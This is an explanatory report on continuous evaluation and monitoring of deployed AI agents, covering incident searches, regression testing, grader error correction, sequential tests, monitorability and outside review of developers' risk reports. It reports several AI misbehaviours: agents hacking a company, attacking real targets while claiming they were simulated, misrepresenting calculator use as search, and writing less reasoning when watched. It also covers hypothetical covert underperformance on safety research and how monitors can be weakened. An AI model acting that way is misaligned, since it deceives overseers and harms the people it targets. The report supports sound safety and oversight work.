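The false tip was in Anthropic's logs for 72 days before the company found it. The trace was complete enough to show what had happened, but a trace can't help prevent harm until a person or a monitor examines it. Organisations that run very large numbers of tests cannot have people read every trace, and an unexpected action can look like another routine step.

A developer can fail to notice even a large intrusion by its own agent. An OpenAI agent spent days hacking the technology company Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

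Some developers did not know that their agents could reach the internet. Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. All four evaluations came from the same outside partner. OpenAI describes a similar error in tests by the evaluation company Irregular, which notified OpenAI on 29 July. A developer who believes a test is isolated has little reason to watch for harm outside it. Trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before each run would expose this kind of mistake.

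To look for further cases, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that finds all four known cases could still miss up to 53% of cases, at 95% confidence.

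## How is an AI agent evaluated continuously after release?

Continuous evaluation means repeatedly measuring a system's behaviour after release, on test tasks and in real use. Users, bystanders or security staff discovered many of the failures described in the last section, sometimes weeks after the agent had acted. Continuous evaluation is meant to find such failures sooner and measure how often they happen.

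### Why testing before release is not enough

A pre-release test covers one version of an agent, on tasks its developer thought of. After release, users bring other tasks, and the developer changes the agent's model, instructions and tools. Even an unchanged agent can act differently when given the same request twice. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) adds that an early mistake feeds into an agent's later steps, so the final result can look coherent and still be wrong. A test that scores each decision separately will miss this. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

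The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the problem, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants. They use "monitoring" for any measurement after release and divide it into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | Question | A difficulty that the workshops or papers raised |
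|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift without reliable right answers to compare against |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Little research on how people and AI change each other's behaviour |
| Security | Can the system resist attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
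| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Some gaps affect all six kinds. Participants said they had no trusted standards for methods and tools, and that developers and deployers share too little information. They also did not know how often to measure, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The workshops collected opinions, so they show what practitioners find difficult but not how common each difficulty is.

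### Rerunning fixed tasks after every change

The simplest method is to keep a set of tasks with known correct results and run every new version of the agent on them to check for regressions (changes that make the agent worse). *AgentLens* (2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents nightly, weekly or on request. The system compares the new version with a reference version and notifies the maintainers of any statistically significant drop.

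The deployer also needs to rerun the tasks when it has changed nothing itself, because the supplier may have changed the model. *PRISM* (2026), a system for business chatbots, repeats its full set of tests every day and treats any newly failing test as a sign of drift. But *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model suppliers rarely disclose exact version numbers, so a deployer that notices a drop in performance may be unable to find the cause.

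Repeated testing takes a lot of time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main test has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 574 runs from 52 days, or about 11 a day. It shortened the test by sorting the questions by difficulty, based on past results, dividing them into equal groups, and keeping the question nearest the middle of each group. With 200 questions, the estimated pass rate differed from the full test's by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

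That is accurate enough to track general quality, but far too coarse to detect a dangerous failure rising from, say, 0.5% of runs to 1%. She and Lin did not measure how many regressions the shorter test would miss. They recommend running the full test periodically and choosing the questions again after any major change to the agent.

### Running a new version without letting it act

Some failures appear only on real requests. A developer can send copies of real requests to a new version and record what it would do, while the old version does the actual work. This is often called shadow mode. It is easy with a chatbot, because the developer only has to discard the reply. But an agent needs the result of each tool call to choose its next step, so blocking its calls soon stops the run.

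OpenAI replays past conversations and, for agents, simulates the tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
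3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind and use it to forecast how common that kind will be after release.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real use and compare the result with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurred 15 times in 100,000 messages, for example, a typical forecast might be 10. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved the model sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which it did 21 times as often as forecast.

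The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the frequency of only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour more accurately than an assumption of no change. Among the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate for eight. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it cannot replace tests that deliberately provoke severe failures.

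To extend the method to agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the results of tool calls, using a copy of the original code, records of earlier calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past work and found that it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because it may take steps unlike any in the old records.

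### Releasing to a small share of users

In a staged release, the deployer first gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares their results with everyone else's over the same period. The small share limits the harm from a bad version, and the comparison prevents the deployer from mistaking a change in users' tasks for a change in the agent.

Suppose users start 100,000 runs a day and 1% of those runs use the new version. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs then has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. Some failures take time to develop, so how long the new version has been running matters as well as the number of runs.

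Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that was found only after release. On 26 March 2026 the company released a change that should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A trial with only short sessions would also have missed the bug. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

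On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude write less. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but after users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It now plans gradual releases, waiting periods and broader tests for any change that might make the agent less capable. It also wants more staff to use exactly the version customers have.

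### Grading samples of real traces

The deployer can also grade traces of what the agent has done. A random sample is needed to estimate how often the agent fails. Reviewing the riskiest traces, such as those with irreversible actions or complaints, will find more failures, but the failure rate among them will be higher than in ordinary use, so a deployer that does both has to keep the results separate.

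Fixed checks, models and people can all grade an agent's work. A fixed check, such as whether a file still exists, gives the same result every time but covers only what someone thought to specify. A model can judge a wider range of behaviour, but it makes mistakes. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with human judgment in 60 randomly chosen cases and found agreement in 57. Because this 95% is an overall rate, it does not show how many failures the model missed.

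Some graders miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an agent that handles customers' transactions and found that the model grader caught only about one in five kinds of failure. In one batch the grader flagged nothing, which a manager could easily have taken to mean that the agent was working well.

OpenAI has graded on a much larger scale, monitoring tens of millions of coding runs by its own agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agent, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor may miss the same subtle failures.

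### Planting known failures

Evaluators can plant failures to measure how much a grader or a whole testing system misses, as they can with a human overseer. *AgentEval* (2026) simulated six kinds of update to a model or its instructions, some harmful and some harmless. Its system detected 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

In a pilot with real updates, the system raised 23 alarms, of which eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false. If the borderline cases count as false alarms, about a third were correct. Real changes are often harder to classify than planted ones, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

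Planted failures can also be easier to detect than natural ones. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, missed a larger share of real cases of overreach than of artificial attempts to send data outside. Past incidents therefore make good planted failures, as long as the developer has not already used them to tune the grader.

### Watching for drift in an interviewing agent

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the conditions it works under. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe how the recruitment firm micro1 tried to measure it. The firm's agent, Zara, interviews job applicants by video, conducting roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. From March to August 2026, reviewers graded recordings of 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They scored nine aspects of each interview, including delays, interruptions and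 the structure of the conversation, and flagged critical failures such as lost data.

After adjusting for a difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent, Zara, had improved by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), although its average score hardly changed. A second regular reviewer had joined in May and graded much more strictly than the first. The adjustment was possible because both had graded interviews from the same batches. On those batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower.

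Subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's grades would not have made the two reviewers consistent, because the reviewer who was stricter overall was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with the other's 5.0%. The same problem arises when a company replaces the model it uses as a grader, so it should run the old and new graders in parallel for a while.

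The adjusted rate of critical failures was 2.8% in March, 6.3% in May and 2.5% in August. Comparing only March and August would have missed the rise in May. An outside measure also showed improvement over the summer, as support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Zhang and Esposito caution that they cannot show that the evaluation caused the improvement, because the company had no comparable agent without evaluation.

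Zara's reliability also changed between the updates that the company had recorded. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from such unexplained movement was as large as the biggest change they had seen around an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, but it gives one answer to the question about how often to evaluate. They also derive a general rule, which applies when drift matters more than sampling error:

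weeks between evaluations = √(2 × cost of one evaluation ÷ (cost of uncertainty × rate of drift))

The deployer should evaluate twice as often if drift becomes four times as fast, and half as often if each evaluation costs four times as much.

Williams and colleagues also found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during those periods. Users can check their own records for drift too. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and published evidence of a shift in the agent's behaviour.

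Evidence on how well automatic drift detectors work for agents is still limited. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that recorded events for about ten weeks but covered only 15 real tasks. Nobody had labelled when the agent's behaviour really changed, so the trial could not show whether the detector worked.

### Turning incidents into new tests

After an incident, the developer can recreate the conditions that led to it and add them to the fixed tasks. The old version should fail the new test and the repaired version should pass. If the old version passes, the test is missing a condition that helped cause the incident. A test based on Summer Yue's deleted emails, for example, would need an inbox large enough to make the agent condense its conversation.

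A repair can also be too narrow. If the developer tests only the exact commands that Yue typed, an agent that recognises those phrases will pass, even if it ignores "please stop now". The developer should therefore also test variations on the incident, and keep some of them hidden from the people making the repair.

Developers can use an incident to test their safeguards as well as the agent. After the bug that made Claude forgetful, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more code.

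### What a run of successes proves

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this bound.

A failure rate of 0.3% may be acceptable for formatting errors but not for deleted databases. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 30 times a day at that rate. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

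Small samples can be misleading. The last batch at micro1 was incomplete and contained only 35 interviews. None had a critical failure, and the company's summary gave the critical failure rate as 0.0%, but with so few interviews the true rate could have been as high as 8.2%. The adjusted estimate from the last complete batch was 2.5%.

### Correcting an imperfect grader's count

The share of traces that a grader flags is not the share that contain failures, because the grader misses some failures and raises some false alarms. A standard correction uses the grader's sensitivity (100% minus its miss rate) and its specificity (100% minus its false alarm rate). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

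true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader misses 17% of the traces it should flag and flags 0.4% of those it shouldn't, the rates Anthropic published for its automated reviewer. Its sensitivity is then 83% and its specificity is 99.6%. If it flags 1.0% of all traces, the share that should be flagged is (0.010 + 0.996 − 1) ÷ (0.83 + 0.996 − 1), or about 0.7%.

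In 10,000 traces, there would be about 73 failures, of which the grader would catch 60 and miss 13. It would also flag about 40 of the 9,927 harmless traces, so 40 of the 100 flags the deployer saw would be false.

The corrected rate depends on how well the deployer knows the grader's error rates:

| What the deployer measured | Range for the grader at 95% confidence | Resulting range for the true failure rate |
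|---|---:|---:|
| Grader caught 83 of 100 planted failures | Sensitivity 74% to 90% | 0.7% to 0.8% |
| Grader flagged 4 of 1,000 harmless traces | Specificity 99.0% to 99.9% | 0% to 1.1% |

Each row varies one error rate and keeps the other fixed. When failures are rare, a small uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters far more than a large uncertainty about the miss rate. The deployer should therefore plant failures and also have people check many harmless traces.

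The formula is unreliable when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The formula also fails for a grader that flags nothing, like the one in *Catching One in Five*. The grader's error rates may change when the agent changes, so the deployer has to measure them again after a major update.

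### Testing every week without constant false alarms

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If a deployer runs such a test every week and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The deployer could make each weekly test much stricter, but would then be slower to notice a real problem.

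A sequential test solves this by adding up the evidence from all the runs and using thresholds that allow for repeated checking. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes using the sequential probability ratio test for agents. Suppose a 0.5% failure rate is acceptable and a 1% rate is not. The test keeps a running ratio of the results' probability at a 1% failure rate to their probability at 0.5%.

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, because a failure is twice as likely at a 1% failure rate as at 0.5%. Each successful run multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, which lowers it by about half a percent. It therefore takes about 138 successes to cancel one failure.

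The deployer has to choose two error settings. In this example, it accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when the true rate is 0.5%, and a 10% chance of passing the agent when the true rate is 1%. The test then raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and passes the agent when it falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105. Between these values, testing continues:

| Results so far | Ratio | Decision |
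|---|---:|---|
| 5 failures in 119 runs | 18.0 | Raise an alarm |
| 4 failures in 500 runs | 1.3 | Keep testing |
| No failures in 447 runs | 0.105 | Pass the agent |

The deployer can check the ratio after every run without exceeding the error settings. At either failure rate, the test needs about 1,300 runs on average, compared with about 2,500 for a fixed-length test with the same settings.

This version suits a decision about whether to release an update, because it ends with an answer. If the deployer started a new test after every pass, false alarms would build up again. To monitor an agent all year, the deployer can remove the option to pass and raise an alarm only if the ratio reaches 20. As long as the true failure rate stays at or below 0.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the deployer checks the ratio.

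The year-round version is slow to raise an alarm after a long good period. If the failure rate is 1% from the start, an alarm takes roughly 1,600 runs on average. If the rate rises to 1% only after 10,000 runs at 0.5%, the ratio has typically fallen so low that an alarm takes more than 9,000 further runs. The deployer can avoid this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the deployer can make them as rare as it likes by raising the threshold.

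### Why agents strain these calculations

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but for agents they often aren't. If a developer runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the 1,000 runs provide only 50 independent observations. If none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks is 5.8% rather than 0.3%. Agents can also affect each other. In the UK institute's cyber test, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created.

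One remedy is to treat related runs as a group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random instead of individual comparisons. A deployer could likewise draw all the runs from a customer, project or task together. This usually gives a wider and more realistic uncertainty range.

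The calculations also assume that the tasks stay the same. At micro1, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May, while critical failures became more common. The agent may have become worse, or it may have been doing more interviews of a kind it had always handled badly. Comparing failure rates within each kind of job could help separate these explanations, but the graded recordings did not show which job each applicant wanted.

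An average failure rate also gives all failures the same weight. Suppose one version of an agent makes a $10 mistake in 2% of runs. A new version makes the same mistake in 1% of runs but deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 runs, at a cost of $500,000. The new version fails about half as often, yet its expected cost per 1,000 runs rises from $200 to about $50,100. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of including no deletions.

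The developer can find such failures more efficiently by creating many situations that might prompt a deletion, such as a full disk or a confusing folder name, than by collecting more ordinary runs. Counting how often the agent attempts a deletion shows how it behaves in those situations, but the developer still needs real traces to estimate how often the situations occur.

### From a result to an action

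Evaluation reduces harm only if someone acts on the results. Zhang and Esposito prove a version of this in their model, in which evaluation is worth nothing if the company cannot change its repairs in response. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do after finding an anomaly. A deployer can avoid this by choosing the response to each kind of result in advance:

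| Result | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A new version does worse on fixed tasks or with its first users | Stop the release and return to the previous version |
| Failures rise although the deployer has changed nothing | Narrow the agent's permissions or restore approval gates while looking for the cause |
| The agent takes one severe action outside its task | Remove the permission that made it possible, without waiting for more data |
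| The grader misses too many planted failures | Have people regrade a sample, and stop relying on recent failure rates |

When an update caused the problem, the fastest response is usually to roll back to an earlier version. In the *AgentEval* pilot, a new set of instructions made a customer service agent worse at looking up accounts, and the team reversed the change within hours. But a rollback does not recover deleted data, and it may not help if the supplier has changed the model or users have started bringing harder tasks.

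Narrowing an agent's permissions works even when nobody knows what caused the problem. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, the deployer can remove its ability to delete and let it continue its other work. The deployer should test both this response and rolling back to an old version before it needs them, because the old version may no longer work with the current database, and an agent that loses one permission may look for another way to do the same thing.

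## How far can the tests and the monitors be trusted?

The methods in the last section assume that an agent behaves in a test much as it does in use, and that whoever grades its work can recognise a failure. Several findings from the second half of 2026 weaken both assumptions. Tests and monitors are still useful, but a good result is weaker evidence than it would be if both assumptions held.

### What a monitor can examine

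A monitor is software, often a model, that examines an agent's conduct and raises an alarm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can judge a system's conduct from this material. Each kind of material has its own gaps:

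| Material | What it can reveal | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which files the agent changed, whom it contacted, what it spent | Why it acted, and harm spread over steps that each look innocent |
| Outputs | Errors that someone can check against the task or a known answer | How the agent got the result, and how much better it could have done |
| Written reasoning | A plan, before the agent carries it out | Anything the model did not write down, or wrote down inaccurately |
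| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Signs of a thought that the model never mentions | Anything researchers cannot yet interpret |

For example, reviewers could tell from the agent's method that it had used one fruit fly to represent the whole group, but not whether it had misunderstood the instruction or knowingly taken a shortcut. An overseer would need to see the agent's reasoning to tell which.

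A monitor's reliability also depends on how much of a run it sees at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a run.

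A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is valuable to monitor because models often work through hard problems in text, so a plan to misbehave may appear there first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI companies, described such monitoring as a unique opportunity for safety, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with better monitorability, but this would take more computing power.

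### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure also appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three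 earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Test results are weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, but in 960 of them it writes that it might be in a test. The usual calculation puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.3%, but that limit holds only where the model suspects a test about as often. If it rarely does so in ordinary use, the other 40 runs are better evidence of how it will behave there, and the same calculation for 40 runs gives an upper limit of about 7%. Some of those 40 may not count either, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

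None of this proves that the model behaves differently when it is not being tested. A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it otherwise would. cheema calls such consistency "evaluation invariance" and points out that Anthropic asks it of Claude, while allowing Claude to mention that it suspects a test. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how common the awareness of being tested was but hardly estimated the size, or even the direction, of its effect.

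A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better, because it expects someone to check its work, or worse, because it believes that nothing it does is real. AISI's cyber test, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, gives some evidence of the second. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

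Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could excuse any test failure on those grounds.

Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer models showed far less of this behaviour than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. The results fit both explanations, but only better training would give a reason to expect better behaviour in use.

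Comparing runs in which a model voiced suspicion of a test with runs in which it didn't would not settle whether suspicion changes its behaviour, since the scenarios that look most artificial may also contain the strongest temptations. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the clues that it is a test. Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' coding work with simulated tools. Neither approach helps much if a model comes to suspect a test everywhere, though its conduct in tests and in use should then at least be similar.

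Knowing that they are being watched can also change the evidence that agents leave. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was present.

### When written reasoning stops being informative

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. This can happen when a developer tries to discourage shortcuts, meaning ways of getting credit for a task without properly doing it, by penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions one.

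The model would probably discuss shortcuts less often but might still take as many as before. Anyone following only its reasoning would see the change as an improvement.

Training strengthens whatever earns a better score. A model penalised for writing about a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The penalty does not distinguish between the two. Training favours the unmentioned shortcut, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

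A developer that finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning will be tempted to train the plan away, but this may remove the warning without stopping the cheating. It is safer to penalise only the conduct and keep the reasoning as evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* warns that other changes, such as new training procedures or data sources, might also make reasoning harder to monitor.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. A monitor that accepted Mythos 5's stated belief that its targets were simulated would have excused the attack. Anthropic's automated reviewer avoids this problem because it never receives the agent's explanations. A monitor that does read the reasoning should use it to learn what the agent plans to do, and check separately whether the stated reasons are true.

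AISI concluded in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A fall in detected failures is therefore hard to interpret, because either trend would produce it.

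### Failures that look like ordinary poor work

Most monitors check for actions an agent should not have taken. An agent that quietly does less than it could may take no such action, and a disappointing result has many innocent explanations.

Suppose a model does worse work on safety research than it could, without saying so. An evaluator tests for this by giving it matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items when the work is framed as safety research and 16% when it is framed as capabilities research.

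An open refusal would be easier to deal with than covert underperformance, because the overseer could explain the task's purpose or give the task to someone else. When a model covertly underperforms, the overseer gets a bad result and wrongly believes the model tried.

Such behaviour is hard to spot in a single piece of work. In this example, the model fails 90% of items when it underperforms and 84% when it does not, so a failure is only 1.07 times as likely when the model is underperforming. An overseer who initially put the chance of underperformance at 50% should raise it to just 52% after seeing one failure.

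The pattern shows up only across many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 490 independent items under each framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator also has to guess which framing might matter. Someone who compared long tasks with short ones, for example, could run thousands of items without noticing the difference.

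This kind of failure is especially problematic for a developer that uses its models to research oversight. If an agent builds a weak monitor, the developer may conclude that the method does not work, or may deploy the weak monitor.

### What monitors still catch

Current monitors catch a lot. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records, because current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

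AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* likewise concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. It introduces *Loss of Oversight*, a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expect the foundations of current oversight to erode unless developers intervene. AISI adds that some of this erosion could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

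A researcher from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents by playing the part of a misbehaving model (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). The researcher found weaknesses with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to defeat them. A model's written reasoning is the equivalent of those notes, so this reassurance depends on the reasoning staying informative.

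When an agent's reasoning is unreliable, a monitor can still check its actions. A deployer can block an agent from deleting a database without knowing the reason for the deletion, and can check a bank balance regardless of what the agent wrote about a payment. Action monitoring also combines well with other safeguards, such as undoing suspicious changes or having the model try the step again.

The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether this would be enough to prevent harm. Checking actions works well when the dangerous step is distinctive, such as a large transfer or an upload to an unknown address. It works badly when harm comes from many ordinary steps, and it hardly works at all against covert underperformance, where the problem is something the agent didn't do.

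Developers can also make a weak monitor stronger. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that giving the monitor more computing time helped, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its answers also helped. Rein adds that none of this works if the agent can alter the record. He wants developers to treat an agent's transcripts and actions as untrusted input, and to protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other part of their security.

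### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer's claim that its models are safe usually combines all of this evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is one of the most detailed public examples. One of its sections deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the risk that a model does serious harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument there has several layers:

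- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The harm to expect from the misalignment it knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to find, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably limit the harm if some of this turned out to be wrong.

One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

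METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and did no testing of their own for the review. Anthropic could have redacted any passage or vetoed publication but did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor.

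The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training convinced them. The same safeguards and training would not support the same conclusion about a later model that could do much more damage.

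Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism doesn't imply that the risk is high, but finding no problem is weak evidence that there is none if nobody knows whether the methods would detect it. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

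### What outside review adds, and what limits it

The last of these findings shows one benefit of outside review. A reader of the public report would have thought too highly of Anthropic's monitoring, and only someone with access to the withheld examples could point this out.

Preparing for a review can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic noticed the set in August while gathering material to share with METR.

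Reviewers ask questions that staff may not think to ask each other. METR's follow-up questions during an earlier engagement helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make written reasoning harder to monitor. That engagement led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Trust in these tests is limited mainly by how much access reviewers get, which varies greatly between reviews. In METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, the reviewers could use the model for 10 business days and otherwise relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

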